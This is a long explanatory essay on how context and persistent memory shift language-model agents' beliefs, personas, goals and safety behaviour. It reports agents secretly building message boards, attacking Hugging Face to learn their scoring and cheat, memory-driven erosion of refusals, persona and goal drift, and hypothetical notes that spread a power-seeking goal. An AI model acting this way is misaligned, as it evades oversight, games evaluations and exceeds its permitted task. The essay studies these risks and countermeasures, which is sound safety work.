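Training may not need to cover every note an agent writes, just as an accountant's training doesn't cover the books of every future client. If an agent has learned to test a guess before saving it, correct its notes when the facts change and check the original document when in doubt, it may handle new information well without any feedback on that information.

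*Learning in a world of notes* (2026), from a company called Engram that is unrelated to the Engram paper, provides some evidence for this. Separate models wrote notes on three collections of material: the files of an invented law firm, the sales data of an invented office-supplies business, and Engram's own workspace. A smaller model then learned by reinforcement learning to answer questions with the notes, which stayed fixed during training. The reward combined accuracy with a penalty for cost. On questions it had not trained on, the model was 7 to 20 percentage points more accurate than before training, when it already had the same notes and a carefully optimised prompt.

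The company then let the notes change. After 23 million tokens of edits, the model trained on the first version still beat the untrained one. This suggests that it had learned something about how to use notes, such as which to open and when to check the source files, rather than just memorising their contents. The improvement in translation into Kalamang after reinforcement learning on eleven languages also suggests that such training can teach a model more than the contents of its training material.

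Engram works on memory for AI agents and has a commercial interest in the result. The experiment also tested a fairly small change, because the edited notes still described the same three organisations. The agent only read notes, so the rewards did not shape how it writes them. Training a model at one law firm and then moving it to a firm with different files would be a better test.

Even general habits would reflect the rewards that produced them. Engram's rewards favoured correct answers that used few resources. They would encourage an agent to check a doubtful note when checking often changed the answer, but the penalty for using resources could also teach it to skip checks that rarely mattered. They would not discourage it from using the payroll backup, which is accurate and takes few resources to use. An agent that leaves the backup alone must have learned to respect access rules elsewhere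 in training, and must still apply that lesson when one of its own notes points it to the backup.

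## Long contexts that shift beliefs and dispositions

The same context that teaches a model about a new database can also shift the beliefs and habits it learned in training. The amount of text this takes varies greatly. One false sentence is usually enough to change a model's answer about an obscure film, but a model rarely stops saying that it is an AI, even after hours of work on a coding project.

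### Documents that contradict training

A model that works with a company's files has to trust them over what it learned in training, because the files are newer and more specific. It may then trust a false document just as readily. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with a sentence giving a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film.

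When the sentence came directly before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4% of the time. When the models had already answered from their own knowledge and then received the sentence as a new, conflicting source, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Many of the facts were so obscure that the models had little reason to prefer their own answers.

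The models were less likely to abandon their answers about well-known subjects. After giving its own answer, Llama 4 Maverick switched to the false one 84.6% of the time for the least-known third of the subjects and 53.8% for the best-known third. Across the five models, a tenfold increase in a subject's Wikipedia traffic cut the odds of switching by 58% to 69%.

The wording of the task mattered even more. Models followed the false sentence nearly every time when told to rely only on the document, but 6% to 71% of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. The very high rates in the first test may therefore partly reflect models guessing what the user wanted, rather than a change in what they would say elsewhere. That explanation doesn't work for the model that still repeated the false answer 71% of the time after being told to use its own knowledge.

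Jeripity Venkata attributes the disagreement between earlier experiments to the quality of the documents. In one experiment, researchers replaced a name in an existing passage, and models kept their trained answer 47% of the time. In another, models read fluent text written around a false claim and followed it 96% of the time. A passage with only the name changed still contains details that fit the original name, which makes the falsehood easier to detect.

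Models also sometimes resist documents when they shouldn't. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or are disputed. Those are the facts for which an up-to-date document is most useful. Jeripity Venkata found no similar effect, but used mostly stable facts and measured change by counting edits to a public database.

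Some evidence from activation steering suggests that a model's reliance on its context is a general tendency rather than separate for each fact. In activation steering, researchers add a fixed pattern of numbers to a network's activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a pattern that shifted models between the answer they learned in training and the answer in a document they were given. Although they derived the pattern from simple factual conflicts, it also made models use retrieved documents and stored memories more and follow rules in the prompt better.

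Models also accept a document more easily than they reason well with it. In *MemoReason* (2026), models did markedly worse on reasoning questions about fictitious documents than about factual ones, and direct recall of answers about the factual documents was not the main reason for the gap.

### Ten rounds of debate, or a long book

A model's view on a moral or political question might be easier to change, because opinions have no correct answer to look up. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a task. Some models spent ten rounds debating moral dilemmas and risky requests with a model that disagreed. Others read long political texts or researched political topics online. The table shows how often a model changed its stated position.

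| Model | Debate | Persuasion using facts | Reading | Online research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Grok 4, which did only the reading and research, changed its position 27.2% of the time after reading. The models' actions changed too. Geng and colleagues gave them tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. After a debate, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each switched sides about 40% of the time. In the persuasion tests, stated views changed mostly in the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

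Some of GPT-5's changes were probably towards caution, so a large shift doesn't necessarily mean that safety training has loosened. Claude often refused the risky requests, and its refusals tended to persuade the other model that a request was harmful. Changing one's mind about a moral dilemma after hearing a good argument can also be reasonable. The reading results are more troubling because the model's views moved towards those of the text even though nobody was trying to persuade it.

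The shift from conservative texts generally grew as the models read more, from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while the shift from progressive texts came early or not at all. The models started out leaning progressive, so they had more room to move the other way. When Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each survey question, conservative texts still shifted Grok 4's views about as often. A text's general outlook may therefore matter more than its specific arguments, though this test covered only six texts and ten topics. Some of the shift may also come from models answering close questions differently the second time, and a comparison with neutral texts of the same length would help show how much.

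Online research had less effect than reading, probably because the research software kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. In *Continual Learning Bench*, agents learned more from a full history than from notes. If a fuller record also changes a model's opinions more, developers need to consider that effect as well as performance when they choose a form of memory.

### How many examples it takes to change a character

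The most precise measurements come from contexts that contain examples of someone else's character. Bigelow and colleagues gave models up to 128 questions of the form "is this something you would say?", each with the answer that a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist would give. They measured how likely the model was to answer the next question as that character would.

In their account, each example is evidence for the new character, and activation steering changes the prior. This adds one term to the log-odds formula from the section on flipped labels:

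log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

The other symbols mean the same as before, with b as the prior log-odds and N as the number of examples. The new term is the steering strength, m, multiplied by its effect per unit, a. Steering towards the character is equivalent to starting with a weaker prior against it, so the model needs fewer examples to change.

Berczi, Kim and colleagues found that the same kind of curve fits a stranger case (*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*). They filled the context with harmless biographical answers that are true of Adolf Hitler, such as being born in Austria near the German border, without naming him. Llama 3.3 70B gave Hitler's details as its own about half the time after six facts, and nearly always after 15.

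Suppose b = −6, γ = 2.45 and α = 0.5, using natural logarithms. These values are invented, but they put the change at six examples, as in the experiment. After three examples, the log-odds are −6 + 2.45 × √3 = −1.76, or a probability of 15%. The last column adds steering against the new character, with a·m = −3.

| Examples | Log-odds without steering | Probability of the new character | Probability with steering against it |
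|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.00 | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 3 | −1.76 | 15% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 0.00 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 1.75 | 85% | 22% |
| 15 | 3.49 | 97% | 62% |
| 32 | 7.86 | 99.96% | 99% |

The steering moves the halfway point from six examples to between 13 and 14. With these values, the number of examples needed is (b/γ)², so a prior twice as strong requires four times as many. Training that makes a character less likely can therefore greatly delay the change, but enough consistent evidence still causes it. The curve is steep in the middle, so a developer who tests a model with three examples could easily miss what happens with ten.

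Bigelow and colleagues' formula closely matched the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of 0.98 on data held back from the fitting. These data came from steering strengths between or next to those used in the fit, so nobody can yet use the formula to predict when a new model will change without testing that model first. Very strong steering broke the pattern and made the answers random. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, changed character after only a few examples, faster than the smaller ones, so greater ability doesn't by itself make a model's character more stable. Attackers exploit the same tendency by filling a prompt with examples of bad behaviour.

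In the Hitler experiment, the change affected more than biographical answers. Berczi and colleagues asked unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for alignment from 0 to 100. Llama's score fell from about 92 to about 53. It fell less on a broader set of 38 questions, from about 91 to 74, partly because many of them had little to do with the persona. Researchers had already seen narrow fine-tuning cause similarly broad misbehaviour. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow bad examples in a prompt could do so too, although the team that first described the effect had been unable to reproduce it without fine-tuning.

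To change the model's persona, the facts have to point to a character it already knows well. Up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or the names of birds produced almost no change, though fine-tuning on the same material had changed the persona. This fits the Bayesian account of in-context learning, since Llama's training data included plenty of text about Hitler even though training had never rewarded it for acting like him.

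Berczi and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then putting ordinary AI-assistant answers in its context. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment score after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. More training made the disposition harder to change with context, which is encouraging if the disposition is a good one.

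### Drift in conversations and coding sessions

Few users will give a model a list of facts about a dictator, so it matters whether a model's character also changes in ordinary use. In *The Assistant Axis*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes inside three open models. They recorded each model's activations while it played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and while it answered normally. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for normal answers, which gave a direction in the activations that measures how close a model is to its usual assistant character.

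Another AI then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

The user's latest message seemed to matter more than the length of the conversation. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. So a return to practical questions might move the model back toward behaving like an assistant.

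Answers further from the assistant character were more often harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Lu and colleagues reduced the harm by capping the movement. If h is a layer's activations, v is the assistant direction (taken here to have length 1) and τ is the lowest normal value along it, the method replaces h with

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula adds 2 units of v to reach 5. If the model is at 7, nothing changes. On prompts designed to make the models misbehave through role-play, this method cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. The method requires access to the model's activations, which a developer has but an ordinary customer usually doesn't.

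Coding sessions can be much longer than 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 real sessions donated by volunteers, including one with 9,643 agent steps. The researchers copied the context at various points in a session and added an unrelated question, such as what the assistant's favourite programming language is. A fresh assistant usually answers that it has no preferences, while one with the coding session in its context might choose Python and explain why. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant style, and the researchers compared each answer with one given after meaningless text of the same length.

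In the long session, 17 of 23 models differed from this control by at least 0.3 points. Over the full set of sessions, the change was already there a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. Compacting the context made almost no difference, and shuffled or unrelated sessions had a similar effect. A reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back to their usual style.

This is weak evidence of a change in values. A favourite programming language is a harmless preference, and AI judges from different companies disagreed about whether Claude Sonnet 5 had drifted at all. After the session, some models broke simple formatting rules or wrote far longer answers, but their use of tools didn't get worse.

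### Which dispositions move least

Direct statements of identity were the most stable in Ding and colleagues' tests. Models changed their tone and stated preferences but kept saying they were AI assistants. But Berczi and colleagues' results show that a context aimed directly at identity can change it within a few lines.

A model's trained manner can also outlast instructions to behave differently. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) told models to be sarcastic or cold and followed them for 100 turns. The sarcastic models became less hostile and the cold ones became warmer, as each moved back towards its default. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) suggests that, without a human partner, a model's character tends towards whatever training reinforced most. If so, a habit from training lasts longer than an instruction given at the start of a long conversation,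 which helps only if the habit is better than the instruction.

Newer models are better at keeping to a goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), every agent drifted from its assigned goal when other messages pushed against it. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with later models. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged it to cut emissions. They measured drift as

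GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

where S is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total. A fund with 80% in profitable stocks and 20% in green ones has GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models stayed at about zero.

The newer models often lost this resistance when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in all the tests of this kind. Most of these models resisted an argument against the goal better than a record of another model abandoning it, so the two are evidently different kinds of pressure. In some of the failures, the model named the right goal and bought the right stocks but didn't sell the old ones, which is an incomplete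 correction rather than a change of aim.

How well a model followed its developer's instructions when they directly conflicted with a user's poorly predicted whether it would drift. Release date is also an unreliable predictor. When Ding and colleagues added newer models in September 2026, GPT-6's style barely changed, Claude Opus 5's changed the most (1.20 points), and Claude Fable 5.1's change was in between.

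### Learning from context without copying its conduct

Soares worried about abilities that training never shaped, but these experiments suggest that training can lose its influence over a model's behaviour even when the model gains no new ability. Biographical facts taught Llama no new abilities, but they changed which of its trained behaviours it used. The same flexibility that lets a model learn a company's odd database from a few examples also lets it pick up a character, or another agent's abandoned goal, in the same way. *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk on AI systems that keep learning, points out that many alignment techniques assume a single, unchanging model. A model with fixed weights can already violate that assumption in practice if its behaviour depends on what it has read.

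Developers can't solve this by making models ignore their context, because an agent that never updated its beliefs would be useless in an unfamiliar workplace. Lou and colleagues steered models to rely more on the prompt, which made them better at using documents and following rules. This would presumably also make them more likely to accept a false document.

But a model can learn from context and still keep a stable character. GPT-5.1 used new market data at every step while ignoring messages that urged it to change its goal. GPT-6 barely changed its style after long coding sessions, and GPT-6 Astra, from the same family, depended heavily on its context to learn the ARC-AGI-3 games. Models can evidently learn to use some of their context as information about the task without treating it as a guide to how to behave. It is much less certain that they can still do this under kinds of pressure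 that training never included, since some models that resisted persuasion also copied GPT-4o-mini's drift.

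## Memory that outlasts a session: what happens to values and testing

A model that picks up a new character from its context loses that character when the session ends, unless the model has saved something that restores it. Persistent memory matters for Soares's claim that alignment fails to keep up with ability, because developers shape a model's values and test its safety before anyone knows what the model will remember.

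### How a remembered belief can change a goal

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, made this argument in 2025 in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*. He expects developers to give agents better memory because even a knowledgeable worker is of limited use if they can't learn anything new. Most of what an agent learns, such as which folder a report belongs in, only helps it pursue the goals it already has. But some beliefs change what those goals seem to require. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after realising that meat comes from killing animals.

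An AI trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people might similarly conclude that some animals or AIs are people, and save that conclusion. Its trained values would be the same, but it would apply them very differently. Herd thinks it would be hard to block beliefs like this without also blocking useful ones.

Herd also expected that an agent with memory might reflect on its values and make them more consistent over time, which he called "value crystallization". This could be good or bad for alignment, and the result might depend heavily on what the agent happened to experience. He described his evidence from existing chatbots as noisy. It consisted mostly of reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware or made radical statements after long conversations with one another. He called for proper experiments, which he thought researchers could already run in simulated environments.

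### Why harmful values might spread through notes

In May 2025, Alex Mallen argued in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that the values most likely to end up in memory are those that include a desire for long-term influence. A model with this desire has a reason to pass it on, because a model that shares it in later sessions will help to fulfil it. Most other motives give a model no particular reason to do so. Even if values of this kind are rare at first, they could become common through a shared memory, and Mallen thinks many of them are dangerous.

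He imagines an AI that sometimes objects to how its developer handles AI welfare. Usually it does nothing lasting about this, but occasionally it leaves a prominent note to make later sessions care more. After many such notes, the concern could become strong enough to motivate an attempt to take power over the company.

A rare event like this is easy to miss in testing. Suppose a model writes such a note in one session out of 10,000. The chance of at least one note in n sessions is

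1 − 0.9999ⁿ

which is about 10% for a test of 1,000 sessions and over 99.99% for a deployment of 100,000. The numbers are invented, but they show why a clean test doesn't rule out the problem when a single note can influence every later session. Mallen adds that testers could build an artificial memory as large as a real one, but could not easily reproduce the long chain of events that determines which notes survive.

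Mallen called the risk speculative because nobody had found a clear example. The argument also depends on later sessions acting on the note instead of deleting or reporting it.

### What developers lose when learning continues

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of essays by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, develops both arguments. Herd is a co-author, so the series isn't an independent check on his view. Its third part, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways an agent's values might change after release.

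One problem is that developers lose control over what the agent generalises from. Before release, a company can remove training tasks that teach bad habits, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever job it has. Just as people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, an agent that learns from successful sales might become more manipulative.

Another is reflection. Richard Ngo, an AI risk researcher, uses the term "value systematization" for coming to treat one's existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, as when someone with ordinary moral intuitions becomes a utilitarian. An agent might do this when two of its goals conflict or when its instructions don't cover a new situation. Developers may even encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will reflect on its values and find that it endorses them. An agent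 with memory can then keep its conclusions and perhaps share them. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several other researchers disagree with them about how much agents will reflect on their goals.

The third is the spread of values through shared memory, as Mallen described. Storing memory as text makes one version of this easier. If everything an agent has learned is in ordinary files, anyone, including the agent, can start a copy with the same personality without copying the model's weights.

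Safety measures taken before release also become less reliable. Testers examine a system without the memories it may build up over months of use. Even if a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the agent may find it later and remember it. Subramani and colleagues consider all these risks much more serious when updates are unlimited and unreadable, as changes to the weights can be, than when the agent keeps a limited amount of readable text.

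### Safety before and after memory accumulates

Researchers have since run experiments of the kind Herd wanted. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent three rounds of practice at fixing ordinary software bugs. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, whose weights stayed fixed throughout. It summarised its strategies, and the researchers then put those strategies in its context while asking it to write harmful code.

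| | Requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With stored strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With stored strategies and a reminder | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The reminder told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide independently, and it recovered a little over a quarter of the lost refusals. The size of the drop is striking because nothing in the bug fixes was meant to weaken the agent's safety training. But the comparison was with an agent that had no extra text. Long coding sessions can change how a model responds whatever they contain, so some of the drop may come from the amount of text about coding rather than the lessons in it.

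In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote memories in which a shortcut had earned good ratings, then tested seven models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. One model, given memories of pleasing patients with reassurance, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. On average, the models chose an unsafe action in 71.8% of cases with the memories and in none without them. The reminder reduced the average to 51.4%. The researchers designed the memories to make the shortcut tempting, so these rates don't indicate how often models would act unsafely in normal use.

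A simulation of 100 customer-service conversations was closer to normal use because the agent built up its own memories. Its behaviour stayed stable until about the 60th conversation, then suddenly got much worse. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. That one misleading success seems to have been enough to cause the decline. The timing is approximate because the researchers used only ten test questions at each check. When they instead let models retrain their own weights, safety declined gradually.

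Harm that increases over time doesn't have to come from memory. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran an email assistant on a real mailbox from Enron, an energy company, during the period before it collapsed. Violations such as leaking private information accumulated with or without memory, and the emails themselves were becoming more sensitive. To separate the two causes, the researchers saved copies of an agent's memory at different points and gave each copy the same test requests. They counted a violation as memory-induced, U = 1, only if the agent's answer was unsafe, the same model's answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content could have come from the memory. The rate after ℓ interactions is the average over the test requests x:

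q(ℓ) = average over x of U(x, ℓ)

In two simulated offices with about 4,000 interactions each, this rate generally rose as memory grew. It reached 30% to 50% for systems that searched their whole history broadly, but usually stayed at 10% to 20% for one that kept only recent material. Shuffling the interactions did not remove the trend, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order. The researchers chose requests that were likely to cause trouble. Randomly chosen requests produced fewer violations, but the rate still rose as memory grew.

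Many of these failures were mistakes about information rather than changes in values. In one case, an assistant processed two emails, one promising an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other promising a colleague £25,000. It summarised them as a range for European staff, then told a third employee to expect £20,000. The assistant had no new goal. It made an unsupported promise because it had merged two facts into a general rule.

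Stored preferences can also affect decisions they have no bearing on. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user who was, for example, impatient or careful with money, then tested them on tasks where those traits shouldn't have mattered. The memories made the models' choices worse in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories, though the researchers had refined the scenarios to expose the problem. Repeated summarising could make it worse. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how a mild preference can become stronger each time an agent rewrites it.

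*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tests part of Mallen's argument about goals. A misaligned agent wrote a goal into memory, and after up to 100 unrelated sessions, the researchers tested whether an aligned successor would act on it. In five of the eight settings where the memory grew substantially, the successor acted on the goal almost as often at the end as when the researchers put it directly into memory. The later sessions therefore did not reliably weaken the goal's effect, although they could only add notes, not delete them. This supports Mallen's claim that such a goal can persist. Because the experiment began with a misaligned agent, it does not show how often an ordinary model would write such a goal.

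*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) studied how an aligned model might become misaligned. In its simulations, models that were repeatedly rewarded for breaking the rules quickly became less aligned, and current alignment training gave only limited protection. As in Shao's refund example, the setting rewarded bad behaviour.

### The July 2026 incident

Agents can also use storage that nobody intended as memory to pass on what they have learned. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on difficult hacking tasks that each agent was meant to do alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how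 OpenAI was scoring the test so that they could cheat.

The messages remained when an agent's run ended or when a technical reset erased its recent memory. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation describes how the agent that started the message board handed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. Agents also checked one another's findings, and hundreds took up one discovery only after a second agent had reproduced it. METR concluded that together they reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. All three of Byrnes's ingredients were present, at least for a few days, and the outside evidence was whether the software gave way.

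Training had still influenced how the agents behaved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note for itself and other agents noticed it. Such communication had already appeared during training and became more common over one training run. OpenAI believes it grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation rests on OpenAI's account. If it is right, training contributed to the habit of sharing notes, but much of what the agents told one another was new.

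The incident also shows a limit to what deleting memories can achieve. OpenAI had unknowingly wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt the affected system at the start of July, but agents set up a new one by 8 July. The wipe removed what earlier agents had written, but the new agents had the same tendencies and many of the same impossible tasks.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. OpenAI found that they didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents. This resembles the spread of goals that Mallen feared, but it lasted only days, and the agents were mostly trying to score well on their test rather than gain long-term influence.

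### Reading, deleting and limiting memories

In an article that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in 2026, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, Oxford researcher Fazl Barez worries mainly about systems that retrain during use, because a harmful pattern in the weights is harder to remove than harmful text. A coding assistant might learn that users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, and gradually stop refusing. But the coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested lost nearly half its refusals without any retraining, so a safety test can become outdated even when the weights stay fixed.

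Developers can also reset an agent with text memory to its original state at any time. Redwood Research lists this as a precaution, along with keeping separate memories for different groups of sessions and repeating safety tests during deployment. A company could also use a copy of the model without the memory to monitor the one that has it, though the copy might miss something it lacks the background to understand.

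These precautions work best when someone can tell which memory is harmful. A note telling later sessions to deceive the company would stand out, but a list of tips for fixing bugs or a record of a customer who was happy with a refund would not. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that harmful content can spread to other parts of a memory and survive a clean-up, and that developers lack good ways to check whether a deletion worked. If an agent has already summarised a bad note, deleting the original leaves the summary in place.

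Checking a memory when the agent retrieves it may be easier than judging it in storage, because the request is known by then. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the memory with the request before the agent answers. It caught 97% to 98% of the violations caused by memory in the simulated offices, but its other scores imply that about half of its warnings were false alarms. That might be acceptable if a warning only makes the agent answer without its memory, but much less acceptable if a person has to review each warning.

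Limiting what an agent remembers also reduces the risk, as it did in the system that kept only recent material, but the agent may lose experience it needs.

Memory could also help alignment. Herd's value crystallisation might settle on good values and make a model apply them more consistently. Subramani and colleagues suggest that developers could correct an agent soon after it misbehaves in a new situation, and that the correction would last. An honest agent could also explain its past actions better if it remembered them, and people could check its notes as well as its answers if the notes were readable. None of the experiments above measured these benefits. Most were designed to find harm, so they can't establish whether memory makes a typical agent's values better or worse overall.

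### Testing a path instead of a snapshot

If an agent changes with experience, a test of the newly released version may say little about the one in use six months later. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, propose testing how a system develops over time. They describe its output y as a draw from a probability distribution

p(y | z, x)

where x is the user's request and z is the system's internal state, including its context, memory and weights. If z is the same for every request, one set of tests can describe the system for as long as people use it. If z changes after each session, the same request can lead to a different answer next month.

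Under the proposal, testers would run many copies of the system through long simulated deployments before release, some with ordinary users and some with attackers. At regular intervals, they would pause each copy's learning and test what it can do and what it tends to do. After release, a monitor trained on the results would forecast how a particular customer's system was likely to change, so the company could step in early. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to changes of character within a context is a small example of such a forecast. Al-Tawaha and colleagues did a simple version of the pre-release testing when they tested saved copies of their agents' memory. Their agents worked through a fixed series of interactions, though, whereas in real use an agent's answers affect what its users ask next.

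Pacchiardi and colleagues discuss two reasons why this might fail. A system might be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences in experience lead to very different behaviour. The customer-service agent that changed after one refund may be an example of this sensitivity. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations might reach only the good ones. No number of good simulations can prove that a bad pattern doesn't exist. If 300 independent simulations all end well, the true rate of bad outcomes could still be about 1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no bad outcomes (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For a product with a million separate memories, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 bad outcomes. This estimate also assumes that the simulations were realistic.

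They don't know how common either problem is, and recommend starting with today's agents to find out. They also want developers to build systems that are easier to forecast. A system could stop learning once it had gained more experience than the forecasts could cover, or return to an earlier state when a monitor raised an alarm. Barez similarly proposes limiting how far a system may move from the version that testers examined, and evaluating it again whenever it passes that limit. Returning to an earlier state would also erase anything useful the agent had learned since then, which gives companies a reason to set a generous limit.
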